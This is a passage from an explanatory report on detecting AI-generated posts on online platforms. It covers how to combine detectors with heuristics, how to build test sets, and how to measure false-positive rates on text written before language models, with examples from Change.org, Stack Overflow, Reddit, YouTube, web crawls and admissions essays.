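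Every post starts with a score of −2.2, the logarithm of the one-to-nine odds that a random post is AI-generated. A post with both signals scores 3.6, or a probability of 97%, as in the AND rule. A missing signal lowers the score. A post without the heuristic's mark loses 0.5 points, so a detector flag alone leaves it at about 0.1, or a probability of 52%. Moderators who see only the detector's 64% precision would trust such flags too much.

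Adding up points for each signal is accurate only if the signals are independent. Someone who pastes from a word processor may produce curly quotes, bold labels and em dashes together, and a points score would count that one habit three times. Capping the total points for formatting marks would reduce this overcounting.

*Code2Doc* (Karaman and Akarsu, 2025) used a points score to look for AI-written text in 13,358 descriptions of computer functions. Stock phrases typical of GPT models add 0.3 points, unusually uniform formatting adds 0.2, a nearly complete set of standard sections adds 0.2, and generic language adds 0.1. The program caps the total at 1, but if each signal counts only once, the highest possible total is 0.8 and the cap has no effect.

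The score flagged 387 descriptions, or 2.9%. Karaman and Akarsu set a cautious threshold and acknowledge that they can't say how many flags are wrong, or how much AI text they missed, because they had no descriptions of known authorship. The low share of flags therefore isn't evidence that the score is accurate. An earlier step may also have caused false flags by keeping only descriptions that rated well on measures including completeness and consistent structure. This favoured careful human writing, which would then get points towards a flag for being too complete.

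### Training a model on all the signals

A logistic regression learns the points from labelled examples. It estimates the probability p that a post is AI-generated with a formula such as:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × detector score + b₂ × heuristic match + b₃ × posting speed

The training program chooses the weights (the b values) that best fit posts of known authorship. Unlike a hand-made points score, the resulting model can account for overlap. If two marks nearly always appear together, they share roughly the weight one would have had alone. The model can also use the detector's full score instead of a yes-or-no flag. Its false-positive rate and sensitivity depend on the threshold, which the operator can set to meet a chosen false-positive limit.

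A more complicated model may not do better. In the image study, logistic regression performed about as well as gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees, on images like those in the training data. Gradient boosting can handle missing inputs, but relying on this ability made its results worse when the training data had no missing values. A forum would face the same difficulty with posts too short for a detector score. It could train a separate model for those posts, using only the heuristics.

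A trained model can also learn artifacts in its data. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of human and AI-generated social media posts about disasters, found several in its own texts. A cleaning step left a stray retweet marker in 10.8% of the AI texts and none of the human ones. Placeholders for user names appeared in 42.8% of the ordinary human texts and 6.1% of the ordinary AI texts. A logistic regression given these features would look accurate in testing and then fail on real posts. The weight it gives to a genuine style feature can also depend on the prompts that produced the training examples, since em dashes appeared in 21.3% of AI texts with an emotional framing and 0.3% of the others.

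The model's probabilities also depend on the share of AI text in its training data. Researchers often train on equal numbers of human and AI texts. If such a model gives a post a 90% probability of being AI-generated, but only 10% of the forum's posts are, the correct probability is 50%. The operator can fix this by subtracting 2.2 from b₀, which changes the starting odds that a post is AI-generated from 1:1 to 1:9.

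### A combined detector on Change.org

The petition site Change.org provides the clearest published example of an open-source detector combined with rules for one platform. In 2023 it introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, wanted to know how many people used it. They had only public data, so they built a classifier from three yes-or-no signals:

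- Desklib's open-source detector gives the petition a probability above 0.9 of being AI-generated.
- The petition has more than 100 words, because the tool's drafts were usually at least that long.
- The petition's code contains an even number of line-break tags, because the tool's drafts usually had this pattern between paragraphs.

To get AI examples, the researchers gave Change.org's tool the subjects of petitions from 2022 and saved 1,125 of its drafts without posting them. For human examples, they took 1,125 petitions from before the tool existed, excluding those whose subjects they had used as prompts. They trained a decision tree, which sorts petitions through a series of yes-or-no questions, on 1,576 of these texts and tested it on the other 674. Three yes-or-no signals allow only eight combinations, so the tree amounts to a list of which combinations to flag.

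The two heuristics would be poor detectors alone. The median petition had 110 words before the tool arrived, so the length rule matches more than half of human petitions. Anyone who leaves a blank line between paragraphs could produce an even number of line breaks. Both rules make more sense as extra conditions for a petition that Desklib already flags. They also depend on one version of the tool. Petitions became much shorter when Change.org briefly switched to a different language model in mid-2024, after the period that Corpus and colleagues classified.

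The classifier had 99% accuracy, 99% precision and 100% sensitivity on the test petitions. Corpus and colleagues then applied it to 361,635 English-language petitions from 2022 and 2023. In the week of December 11, 2023, it flagged 67.9% of petitions in the three countries with the tool and 27.7% in Australia, which didn't have it yet. Some of the Australian flags probably came from people using ChatGPT or similar programs.

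But the classifier also flagged 8.8% of petitions from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, while the test results imply a false-positive rate of about 1%. With a false-positive rate of 8.8%, precision on the test petitions would have been about 92% instead of 99%. Corpus and colleagues don't explain the gap, and a change in how people write can't easily explain it, because the human test petitions also came from before the tool's release. Their main conclusions don't depend on the classifier, because they compared countries with and without access to the tool, not flagged and unflagged petitions.

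Corpus and colleagues report results only for the complete classifier, so it isn't clear whether adding the length and line-break rules improved on Desklib alone. No platform study seems to have published that comparison. The closest evidence is Shan and colleagues' finding that adding measures of style to a neural detector substantially improved the detection of AI-edited text. Their measures, such as vocabulary variety, don't depend on a site's formatting or account data.

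A platform can compare the detector alone with the combined system by running both on the same labelled posts. It should set both to the same false-positive rate before comparing how much AI text they catch. Otherwise, an AND rule will nearly always seem to reduce false flags, even if a stricter threshold on the detector alone would have done so while catching more AI posts.

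## Testing the combined detector on generated and human samples

An operator needs posts of known authorship to measure a combined detector's error rates. Posts from before ChatGPT can serve as the human examples. The operator usually has to generate the AI examples, because most people who post chatbot text don't say so. The test will predict performance on the live site only if these examples resemble the AI-generated posts that users submit.

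### Building the test set

A good first test pairs each human post with an AI post on the same subject, so the detector can't do well just by picking up a difference in topic. The operator samples old posts, gives a language model the title or thread of each one, asks it for a new post, and applies the same cleaning, minimum length and rules to both.

The human sample should match the site's usual mix of authors. *SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its human examples were all accepted answers with more than five upvotes, written by users with over 1,000 reputation points. This excludes most newcomers, so the test can't measure how often the detector flags their answers.

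Rare kinds of post need extra attention in testing. For its test set, *CrisisFake* took human posts about disasters from each of 158 groups in turn, defined by event, topic, source and length, so that common kinds of post didn't dominate. It drew the posts for setting thresholds from other disasters, roughly in proportion to the number of posts about each, so that a few unusual events wouldn't shift the thresholds. A forum could likewise set its threshold on a proportional sample and then test the detector on extra posts from its smaller sections.

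The generated posts should reflect what people on the site use chatbots for. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* took real posts from 2018 to 2021 and used different tasks for different platforms. For the blogging site Medium, models either polished an article or wrote one from its title and summary. For Quora and Reddit, they either polished a reply or answered the question. A forum that allows light AI editing should keep the polished posts in a separate group, because flagging one may be a mistake under its rules.

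The operator should also ask for posts about as long as the originals, and report the results for each model separately, because an average can hide a model whose posts the detector rarely catches.

### Traces that generated posts lack

Posts generated through a model's API are a poor test of heuristics, because citation codes and tracking tags get into a post when someone copies it out of a chat application. For their Reddit test, Ibrahim and Zaki also asked for "plain casual prose" and nothing except the post itself, which discourages Markdown and leftover replies to the user. This suited their purpose, since they were testing detectors alone. On such posts, an OR rule that looks for these marks would catch hardly any additional generated posts, and an AND rule would miss nearly all of them, however useful the marks are on the live site.

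A test of the combined detector needs some answers pasted from ordinary chat applications, as in the earlier check of the formatting rules. Several people should write the prompts, and the operator should export the resulting posts the same way as the old human-written ones.

Rules based on posting speed and account history are harder to test, because a generated sample has no real account behind it. The operator can still measure how often these rules flag old human accounts. Measuring how many AI accounts they catch requires confirmed cases, such as users who admitted to pasting chatbot answers, and those users may not be typical.

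### Separate posts for the threshold and the results

Error rates should be measured on different posts from those used to set the threshold. If an operator picks the score that exactly 1% of the sampled human posts exceed, the false-positive rate on that sample is 1% by construction. The rate on other posts may be higher or lower. If the detector and heuristics are combined using trained weights, fitting those weights requires a third set of posts.

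A random split can put posts by the same person, or about the same event, in both the training and test sets. A detector may then do well by recognising someone's habits. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by keeping all of a user's messages in the same set. *CrisisFake* split its posts by disaster, using 42 disasters for fitting and calibration and nine others for the final test.

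Each detector used a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of human texts in the calibration posts. On the nine test disasters, the same thresholds flagged between 1.4% and 6.7% of human texts, depending on the detector. A forum that wants to flag no more than 1% of human texts should therefore set its threshold for a lower rate, perhaps 0.5%, and check the result on other posts.

The operator should run the final test only after settling the rules. An operator who adjusts a rule because of a disappointing result and retests on the same posts is using them for tuning, and needs new posts for an unbiased measurement.

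### The Reddit calibration

The Reddit test by Ibrahim and Zaki is a cheap example to follow, since generating all the texts cost less than ten dollars. They randomly sampled 300 old posts from advice and emotional-support communities, and asked each of the four models for a first-person post of 250 to 450 words. For comments, they gave the models the title and up to 1,500 characters of the post, and the models wrote a practical reply of 120 to 300 words.

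The human side was much larger, with 68,260 posts and 56,329 comments from the same kinds of community. The researchers set no threshold, but they published the mean and spread of the scores, from which it is possible to estimate what a moderator would get from Fast-DetectGPT with a threshold that flags 1% of human text:

| Model | AUROC, posts | AI posts caught (estimate) | AUROC, comments | AI comments caught (estimate) |
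|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.966 | 55% | 0.794 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.916 | 30% | 0.664 | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.889 | 28% | 0.585 | 2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.875 | 19% | 0.552 | 1% |

The estimates assume that the scores follow a bell curve. That assumption reproduces all eight published AUROCs to within 0.005, but the extremes of the real distributions may differ, so the percentages are rough. By these estimates, the detector would miss almost half of GPT-4o's posts despite an AUROC of 0.966. On comments from GLM-5.2, it would flag AI and human text at about the same rate.

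Binoculars did better on comments, but Ibrahim and Zaki judged its separation too weak to use it for DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. Its results at a strict threshold would also be modest. Human comments averaged 0.983 with a standard deviation of 0.076, so, again assuming a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them would be near 0.81. The average GPT-4o comment scored 0.835 and would pass as human at that threshold. The published threshold of 0.901 would catch most GPT-4o comments but also flag about 14% of human ones.

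Comments are harder, possibly because the detector scores each reply without the post it answers. A model replying to a post about a leaking 1950s boiler will use words that look unlikely without that post, as in the capybara example. An operator could test this by giving the detector the original post as context and scoring only the reply.

The AI posts were all at least 250 words long, so the results are probably too favourable for a site where people paste short answers. A forum copying this test should request AI posts of the lengths its users write. The 300 titles also came only from advice and support communities. The models wrote every AI text from scratch, so the test did not cover posts that a person drafted and a chatbot polished.

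### Overlap with the detector's training data

Testing a detector on posts from its own training collection makes it look better than it is, as open Pangram's drop from 89.9% to 72.5% showed. Visokay and colleagues left out the *EditLens* texts when testing open Pangram but kept them for Binoculars, because Binoculars had not been trained on labelled examples. An operator comparing several detectors therefore has to check each one's training data separately. Overrating a detector would also make any estimate of how much AI text a site contains too low.

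Old forum posts can also overlap with training data. OSM-Det's training data includes Reddit, Quora and Medium posts from 2018 to 2021 as human examples. A Reddit community that tests OSM-Det on its posts from those years may be reusing some of them, and would then underestimate the false-positive rate. Posts from 2017 would be safer. With Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT, overlap could instead increase false positives, because old posts may look unusually predictable if the underlying language model was trained on the forum.

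OSM-Det also did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. It correctly classified 97.9% of a held-out fifth of its own benchmark, but its AUROC was only 0.603 on the Reddit and Telegram messages that Trokhymovych and colleagues collected. The comparison is harsh because those messages averaged about 150 characters and covered 17 languages, while OSM-Det's benchmark was in English. Still, it shows that accuracy on the benchmark is a poor predictor of performance on a different kind of post.

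### Differences created by the test itself

The human and AI texts in a test can differ for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. *CrisisFake* is the best-documented case. It contains four versions of each of 3,000 disaster posts:

- the original human post
- the same post after a model corrected only its spelling, grammar and punctuation
- a new post that a model wrote from a list of the original's facts
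- the AI post rewritten to express fear, sadness, anger or hope

The first two count as human and the others as AI. OSM-Det's scores hardly separated the two groups (AUROC 0.521), so changing the threshold couldn't make it useful on these texts. At its default threshold, it flagged 39.0% of the AI texts and 37.8% of the human ones. A stricter threshold, chosen on the calibration disasters, reduced these rates to 10.4% and 6.7%.

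Retraining only OSM-Det's final layer on disaster posts raised the AUROC to 0.817. The score was nearly the same on the disasters used to choose the settings (0.819), so the detector hadn't simply memorised particular events. But it may have relied on the stray retweet markers, user-name placeholders and em dashes described earlier. The same process had produced the training and test texts, so both contained these features, even though they covered different disasters.

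To see how much such marks mattered, the researchers trained a simple classifier on five yes-or-no marks and two measures of length, with no information about the wording. It distinguished original human posts from the factual AI ones with an AUROC of 0.784. The retrained detector scored 0.733 on the same comparison. When the researchers removed the marks from all the texts and trained it again, it scored 0.594, losing about 60% of its advantage over guessing.

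The retweet markers were left over when the researchers deleted user mentions that the generating model had invented. The model did write the em dashes itself when asked to add emotion, but the factual AI posts contained them less often than the human originals did (0.3% against 0.8%). A forum that tested an em-dash rule on the emotional posts would think it useful, but if it tested the rule on the factual posts, it would take em dashes as a sign of human writing.

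The poor results for OSM-Det apply mainly to very short posts. The four versions averaged 13 to 17 words, below every minimum length described earlier. In 7% of cases the corrected human post and the factual AI post were identical, so no detector could have told them apart.

An operator can use the same check on a new test set. If a simple classifier can separate the two groups using only length, links and punctuation, the operator should find out where each difference comes from. A difference is a legitimate signal if it also appears when people paste real chatbot answers into the site, but the operator has to remove any that comes from the cleaning program or the prompt.

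When Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, one of the three models it used to generate text, GPT-5.5, wrote about one and a half times the requested length. The testers cut its passages at the end of a sentence, but unlike the others, these passages then stopped in the middle of a thought. The testers removed the last sentences of the other passages too, so that the detectors couldn't benefit from the difference.

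### Prompts that don't match real use

A test can also mislead because its prompts are too simple. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) argue in *WETBench* that most tests on Wikipedia text have this fault, because they ask a model to write a whole article from its title. Editors are more likely to want a new paragraph, a summary of an existing article or a more neutral version of a biased sentence. *WETBench* covers these three tasks with 101,940 human and AI texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Trained detectors averaged 78% accuracy, and zero-shot detectors averaged 58%, not far above guessing.

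The prompt greatly affected how closely the AI text matched human wording. When a model had only the article and section titles, its English paragraphs shared almost no wording with the human ones (0.02 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 1). With questions about the paragraph's content and relevant passages from the web, the score rose to 0.25. Quaremba and colleagues used the richer prompt for their test. It arguably gives the model too much help, because the questions came from the human paragraph, which an editor writing something new wouldn't have. The difficulty of detecting AI text on Wikipedia may be somewhere between the levels the two prompts produce.

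In the Epoch AI test, detectors did worse on text that imitated a particular style than on plainly prompted text. A forum that tests its detector only on plainly prompted text will therefore overestimate how much AI text it catches from users who prompt more carefully. It should report results for the two kinds of text separately, since nobody knows how common each is among its users.

Testing on text from real AI-run accounts is a useful check on results from generated examples. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained three detectors on human messages paired with AI imitations, from which they removed telltale dashes and curly quotes unless the person being imitated used them. The detectors had AUROCs of 0.961 to 0.969 on new users from the same collection, but only 0.714 to 0.722 on Fox8-23, a set of posts from Twitter accounts that had revealed themselves to be AI-run. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC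 fell from 0.681 to 0.543.

Fox8-23 is also biased, because it includes only bots whose operators were careless enough to let them be identified. In the main collection, some of the "human" messages may have come from a chatbot. The Reddit messages date from 2018 or earlier, but the researchers downloaded the Telegram chats in April 2025 and took test messages from the later part of each user's history.

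### How many posts a test needs

If the detector flags none of n independent human posts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, the same limit given earlier for text searches. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of no false flags if the true rate is p, equal to 5%.

In the Epoch AI test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages. Their actual false-positive rates on such text could still be as high as 3/495, or about 0.6%. On a forum with 10,000 human posts a day, a 0.6% rate would produce about 60 false flags daily.

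Epoch AI points out that the 495 passages weren't fully independent, because each of the 99 authors contributed five. If a detector that flags one passage by an author tends to flag the others, the sample provides less evidence than 495 independent passages would. In the extreme case, where all five of an author's passages always get the same verdict, the sample amounts to 99 authors and the limit rises to about 3%. A forum should therefore sample many authors and take only one or two posts from each.

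Larger samples are necessary for lower rates, and every false flag raises the number further:

| False flags found | Upper limit on the true rate | Posts needed to support 1 in 1,000 | Posts needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 | 105,000 |

Few operators could verify the authorship of 30,000 new posts, but many forums have that many old ones.

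The AI sample can be much smaller because sensitivity doesn't have to be measured so precisely. With 300 posts from one model, an estimate of 55% is accurate to within about six percentage points, which is enough to tell a useful detector from a useless one. The money is therefore better spent on more models and more kinds of prompt than on thousands of posts from one model.

Errors can also be concentrated in one kind of writing. Originality.ai, the third detector in the Epoch AI test, flagged 19 human passages, or 4%. Sixteen of them were fiction. It flagged 10% of the human-written fiction, compared with 1% of the blogs and scientific writing. A forum with a creative-writing section would want to measure that section's false-positive rate separately.

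### A trial on Stack Overflow

SOGPTSpotter, the Stack Overflow detector, prompts ChatGPT to answer each question, which gives it a reference answer that a general detector doesn't have. A neural network turns the reference and the user's answer into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. If they are similar enough, the program flags the user's answer. Ma and colleagues trained the network on 6,000 questions, each with a human answer, a reference answer and another ChatGPT answer, so that the reference would end up closer to the other ChatGPT answer than to the human one.

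Training used 80% of the questions, tuning 10% and the final test 10%. The detector caught 96.7% of the AI answers with a precision of 98.6%, which implies eight false flags among 600 human answers, or 1.3%. Half of the test answers were AI-generated. If 5% of answers on the live site were AI-generated, the same error rates would give a precision of about 79%.

The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, fell from 97.6 out of 100 for ChatGPT to between 91 and 93 for Llama 3, Claude 3 and Gemini. Even these scores are probably higher than a moderator would get, because Ma and colleagues used the same model to write both the reference answers and the answers to detect, and a moderator doesn't know which chatbot a user chose.

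They also tried the detector on 50,000 real Stack Overflow answers posted between November 30, 2022 and April 30, 2024. It flagged 146. They selected 50 of these and submitted edits replacing each answer's text with a notice that the content was AI-generated. Reviewers accepted 47 of the edits, and the site then deleted those answers.

The 94% acceptance rate isn't a reliable measure of precision. The reviewers knew the detector's verdict before they decided, and nobody mixed in unflagged answers to test whether the reviewers would accept a false accusation. Even if all their decisions were right, the sample was only 50 answers, so the precision could be from about 84% to 98%. The trial also gives no estimate of sensitivity, because nobody checked the other 49,854 answers for missed AI text.

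The detector also flagged fewer answers than expected from its false-positive rate on the test set. At that rate, it should have flagged more than 600 of the 50,000 answers even if nearly all of them were human, but it flagged 146 in total. It evidently behaved differently on live answers than on the test set, so its sensitivity may have differed too.

A more convincing trial would have reviewers judge a mix of flagged and unflagged answers of similar length without seeing the detector's verdicts. Reviewers also make mistakes, so any admissions by posters that they used AI would be valuable.

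Two of the three rejected edits were to answers of fewer than 30 tokens, and the third was to an answer that was mostly code, which suggests that heuristics could help. A minimum length that excluded answers of 50 tokens or fewer would have removed eight of the 50 answers, and reviewers accepted 41 of the other 42 edits. The sample is too small to prove that a minimum length helps, but Stack Overflow could easily test it on a larger one.

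## Checking false positives on text written before language models

People almost certainly wrote a forum's posts from 2017, which is usually impossible to prove for recent posts. These old posts, the site's pre-LLM baseline, give the operator plenty of human text with the site's own slang, templates and quoting habits. Nearly every flag on them is false, so the share that the system flags directly measures its false-positive rate. The check is worthwhile even after a good result on labelled examples. For example, the Change.org classifier had a false-positive rate of about 1% on its test petitions but flagged 8.8% of petitions from early 2022.

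### Running the system on old posts

The operator should run the system on old posts as it runs on new ones, with the same cleaning, minimum length, threshold and rules. Even small differences in cleaning can change the result. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, removing page headers and copies of the essay question changed the detector's verdict on 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to something else. An operator who cleaned the old posts more carefully than the live ones would underestimate the false positive rate on live posts.

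The program should record whether the detector, a heuristic or both caused each flag. The operator can then count the flags in three ways:

- **By year.** A steady rate suggests that the system isn't sensitive to gradual changes in the site. A rise before ChatGPT's release could mean that some people were already posting machine text, or that human writing was changing.
- **By length.** The site's posts may be shorter or longer now than they used to be, so a single overall rate can mislead.
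- **By community.** A low average can hide one section where the system makes most of its mistakes.

Small communities provide few old posts to test, so their measured false-positive rates can be high by chance. Suppose the operator samples 300 old posts from each of 50 communities, and the true false-positive rate is 1% everywhere. The average community will have three false flags, but one or two will have seven or more. The operator should test those communities again on new samples before giving them separate thresholds.

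Someone should also read the flagged posts. If many contain the same signature or quoted song lyrics, a cleaning rule may fix the problem. The operator then has to measure the improvement on old posts that weren't used to write the rule.

### Choosing the cut-off date

A later cut-off gives the operator text closer to what people write today, but also includes more machine-written text. Researchers have used three main dates.

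The earliest cut-off is January 1, 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-2. Dutta and colleagues name this date, but they ran their tests on comments from 2019, and GPT-2's staged release began that February. This probably made little difference, because few people had a reason to post GPT-2's output as comments. The bigger drawback of such an early date is that the site and its users may have changed a lot since then, and a forum founded in 2020 has no posts that old.

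Visokay and colleagues chose January 2022 as their cutoff, around when the GPT-3.5 models came into use. They accept that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had produced some web text by then, but consider the amount negligible. Any flags on that machine-generated text would count as false positives, so the measured false-positive rate would be slightly too high.

The latest cutoff date for this check is ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. The admissions study treats its 2022 applications as human-written, but the deadline was December 1, one day after the release, so a few applicants could have used ChatGPT.

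If a share c of the old posts is in fact AI-generated, the measured rate is:

flag rate on old posts = false-positive rate × (1 − c) + sensitivity × c

Suppose 0.5% of the old posts are AI-generated and the detector catches 72% of AI text. A true false-positive rate of 1% would then appear to be 1.36%, over a third too high, while a true rate of 4.5% would appear to be 4.84%, less than a tenth too high. The cut-off date therefore matters more when the detector's false-positive rate is low.

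Comparing flag rates across years can help an operator choose where to end the baseline. When the admissions study counted Pangram's "mixed" verdicts as AI use, the detector flagged at least one essay from 6.3% of applicants in 2020, 7.2% in 2021 and 11.9% in 2022. The last increase is too large to be chance. Applicants in 2022 may have used early AI writing tools or newer grammar checkers, or written differently. An operator who sees a similar jump in 2022 should probably end the baseline in 2021.

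### The audit of Reddit and YouTube comments

The most direct test of this method on social media is an audit by Dutta and colleagues. They collected 60,000 YouTube comments on news videos from CNN, MSNBC and Fox News, and comments from the Reddit communities r/democrats, r/Republican and r/BlackPeopleTwitter, which discusses tweets by Black people.

The researchers tested four main detectors. They used Binoculars and RADAR off the shelf. RAIDAR and Ghostbuster need training, and the researchers set them to flag 1% of human text in the original test data. RAIDAR uses a language model to rewrite a text and measures how much the text changes, on the theory that models make fewer changes to machine writing. Ghostbuster uses the probabilities that several weaker language models assign to each word. The table shows the percentage of 2019 comments that each detector flagged.

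| Detector | r/democrats | r/Republican | r/BlackPeopleTwitter | CNN | MSNBC | Fox News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIDAR | 17.9 | 11.2 | 8.7 | 13.9 | 16.9 | 14.8 |
| Ghostbuster | 13.3 | 18.1 | 12.5 | 17.3 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Binoculars | 15.2 | 14.6 | 21.4 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| RADAR | 62.5 | 40.0 | 72.9 | 66.0 | 69.2 | 65.6 |

None of these detectors was accurate enough to moderate the comments it was tested on. Even the lowest false positive rate in the table, 8.7%, would produce 870 false flags per 10,000 human comments. The false flags were also hard to explain. One human comment labelled as AI was an all-capitals complaint about a politician's "crimes and bribes", ending in three exclamation marks. The researchers compared wrongly and correctly classified comments on length, sentence complexity and variety of words, and often found no substantial difference.

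The 2024 figures show why a platform needs a baseline. Binoculars flagged 15.1% of r/democrats comments from that year, but it had flagged 15.2% in 2019, so the 2024 rate doesn't show that AI wrote about 15% of them. On r/Republican, the rate fell from 14.6% to 10.0% over the same period.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that the detectors flag liberal discussion slightly more often than conservative discussion, but the evidence for a general political bias is weak. RAIDAR and RADAR flagged r/democrats much more often than r/Republican, but Binoculars flagged the two at nearly the same rate, and Ghostbuster flagged r/Republican more often. On YouTube, all three detectors tested flagged more comments from MSNBC than from Fox News. But the researchers also class CNN as liberal, and two of the three flagged its comments less often than Fox's. The published margins of error imply that each Reddit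 rate comes from only about 500 comments, so gaps of a few percentage points could be due to chance. Differences in topic or length might also explain some of the larger gaps.

The results for r/BlackPeopleTwitter are mixed too. RADAR and Binoculars flagged its comments more often than those of the two political communities, while RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged its comments less often. Switching detectors could therefore change which of a forum's communities gets the most false flags.

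The pattern was more consistent for YouTube comments about LGBTQ+ people. Ghostbuster flagged 27% to 30% of those written in 2019, compared with 17% to 21% of comments in general. RAIDAR flagged 19% to 21%, versus 14% to 17% in general, and RADAR's rates were also slightly higher. The researchers selected these comments by subject, so the results don't show how often the detectors flag LGBTQ+ writers.

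### Retraining on the wrongly flagged comments

Old posts can also help improve a detector. Dutta and colleagues adapted a method for finding COVID-19 misinformation. Posts from before the pandemic can't contain such misinformation, so any that the misinformation classifier flagged were false positives and made useful training examples. Retraining on them cut that classifier's false-positive rate on old posts from 14.3% to 0.2%.

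For AI detection, the method works as follows:

1. Train the detector on old human comments and AI-rewritten versions of the same comments.
2. Run it on other old comments, where every flag should be false.
3. Take the half of the false flags that the detector was most confident about, label them human and add them to the training data.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the false-positive rate reaches 1%.

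RAIDAR's average false-positive rate on the three YouTube channels fell modestly, from 15.2% to 11.9%, which is still far above the 1% target used in training. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that COVID-19 posts have a distinctive subject, while human and AI comments can be about the same things.

On comments from 2024, the average flag rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.7%. Many of those flags may have been correct, in which case the retrained detector was right to keep them. But the detector may instead have learned the topics and names in the 2019 comments, which would help little with later ones. Dutta and colleagues don't report how much AI text the retrained detector caught, so their results don't show which explanation is right. A platform that tries this method should keep some old posts out of the retraining and test the detector on a sample of AI posts after each round.

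### Thirty crawls of the old web

Visokay and colleagues used a much larger baseline of 30 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, taken between January 2019 and December 2021. The archive saved each page at the time, so the text can't include later edits made with a chatbot. The newer pages they wanted to measure came from the same archive.

The table gives the percentage of old pages that each detector flagged at the threshold meant to flag 1% of human text. All rows except the last cover only pages in English, of which there were about 1.34 million.

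| Old pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| .com sites | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| .gov sites | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| .edu sites | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| 900–1,800 characters | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| English plus another language | 28.5 | 2.8 |

The pages with a second language made up about a quarter of all pages containing English, but the published rates imply that they produced about two-thirds of open Pangram's false flags. Binoculars did not show this problem. The second language can come from just a menu or footer, so the article itself may be entirely in English. Both this and the clustering of false flags within particular sites fit the researchers' suspicion that site templates triggered the detector. On a platform with one template, this kind of error could affect almost every post or almost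 none.

Binoculars had a lower false-positive rate on longer pages, as expected, but open Pangram's rate was highest on the longest pages. Raising the minimum page length would therefore have reduced Binoculars' false-positive rate and increased open Pangram's.

An operator should adjust the baseline to the current mix of posts, because the false positive rate varies with post length. Over half of the old pages were in the longest group, which helped keep Binoculars' overall rate down to 3.0%. On a site with 60% of posts in the shortest group, 30% in the middle and 10% in the longest, the same rates for each group would give an overall rate of 5.3%.

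Some of the flagged pages could in theory have been early machine text. Visokay and colleagues checked this by running the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 old pages, 670 from each snapshot. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that open Pangram had flagged. On the RAID benchmark, which includes text from GPT-2, Pangram 4 caught 96% of the AI texts that the open model caught, so it should have flagged most of the 1,593 pages if they had been machine-written.

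This is strong evidence that the open model's flags were errors, but weaker evidence about Pangram 4's false-positive rate. Detection companies need a lot of human text for training, and old web pages are an obvious source, so Pangram 4 may do better on old pages than on new human writing.

### Reviews, essays and abstracts

False positive rates are much lower on other kinds of text. *Gen-Review* (Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2025) ran Binoculars on 124,615 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. Binoculars flagged six of the 35,484 reviews for the 2018 to 2022 conferences, or about one in 6,000. It flagged none for 2023, then 217 for 2024 and 327 for 2025.

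This low false-positive rate on older text makes later flags much more credible. If the rate stayed the same, only about five of the 28,028 reviews for 2024 would be falsely flagged, so about 98% of the 217 flags would be correct. On r/democrats, where the false-positive rate is 15%, 217 flags could easily all be false.

The same detector had false-positive rates of about 15% to 21% on Reddit comments, 3% on web pages and 0.02% on conference reviews. The reviews are formal, and most are much longer than a comment. Demetrio and colleagues also used a threshold of about 0.85, which is stricter than the 0.901 that the developers of Binoculars used. Dutta and colleagues don't state their threshold, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the text.

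In the admissions study, the percentage of essays flagged depended mainly on which verdicts counted as a flag. The table gives this percentage for each year before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

| Verdicts counted as AI | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
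| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Each applicant wrote about five essays. If false flags were independent, a rate of 2.8% per essay would give about 13% of applicants at least one false flag. The figure in 2022 was 11.9%, so the false flags were spread across many applicants. A platform that acts against a user after a single flag therefore needs to measure its false positive rate per user as well as per post.

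A single type of assignment can affect the false positive rate. In 2022, GPTZero's strictest verdict flagged at least one essay from 1.4% of applicants. Leaving out one of the essays lowered the rate to 0.8%, so over 40% of the wrongly flagged applicants had been flagged only for that essay.

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) tested two methods on abstracts of computer science papers posted between 2020 and 2022 to arXiv, a site for sharing research. Pangram's commercial detector flagged none of them. The other method, Alpha, uses the frequency of certain adjectives to estimate the share of AI text in a group of documents, without classifying individual ones. Its estimate was 13.1% for review papers, which summarise other research, and 1.9% for the rest.

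Review papers may use more of the adjectives that Alpha counts. Without the baseline, someone could have mistaken this difference, which predates language models, for a difference in AI use. Elazar and Antoniak corrected the two groups separately with the Rogan–Gladen formula. They estimated that 12.9% of review papers in 2023 contained AI text, which is about the size of the error they had to remove.

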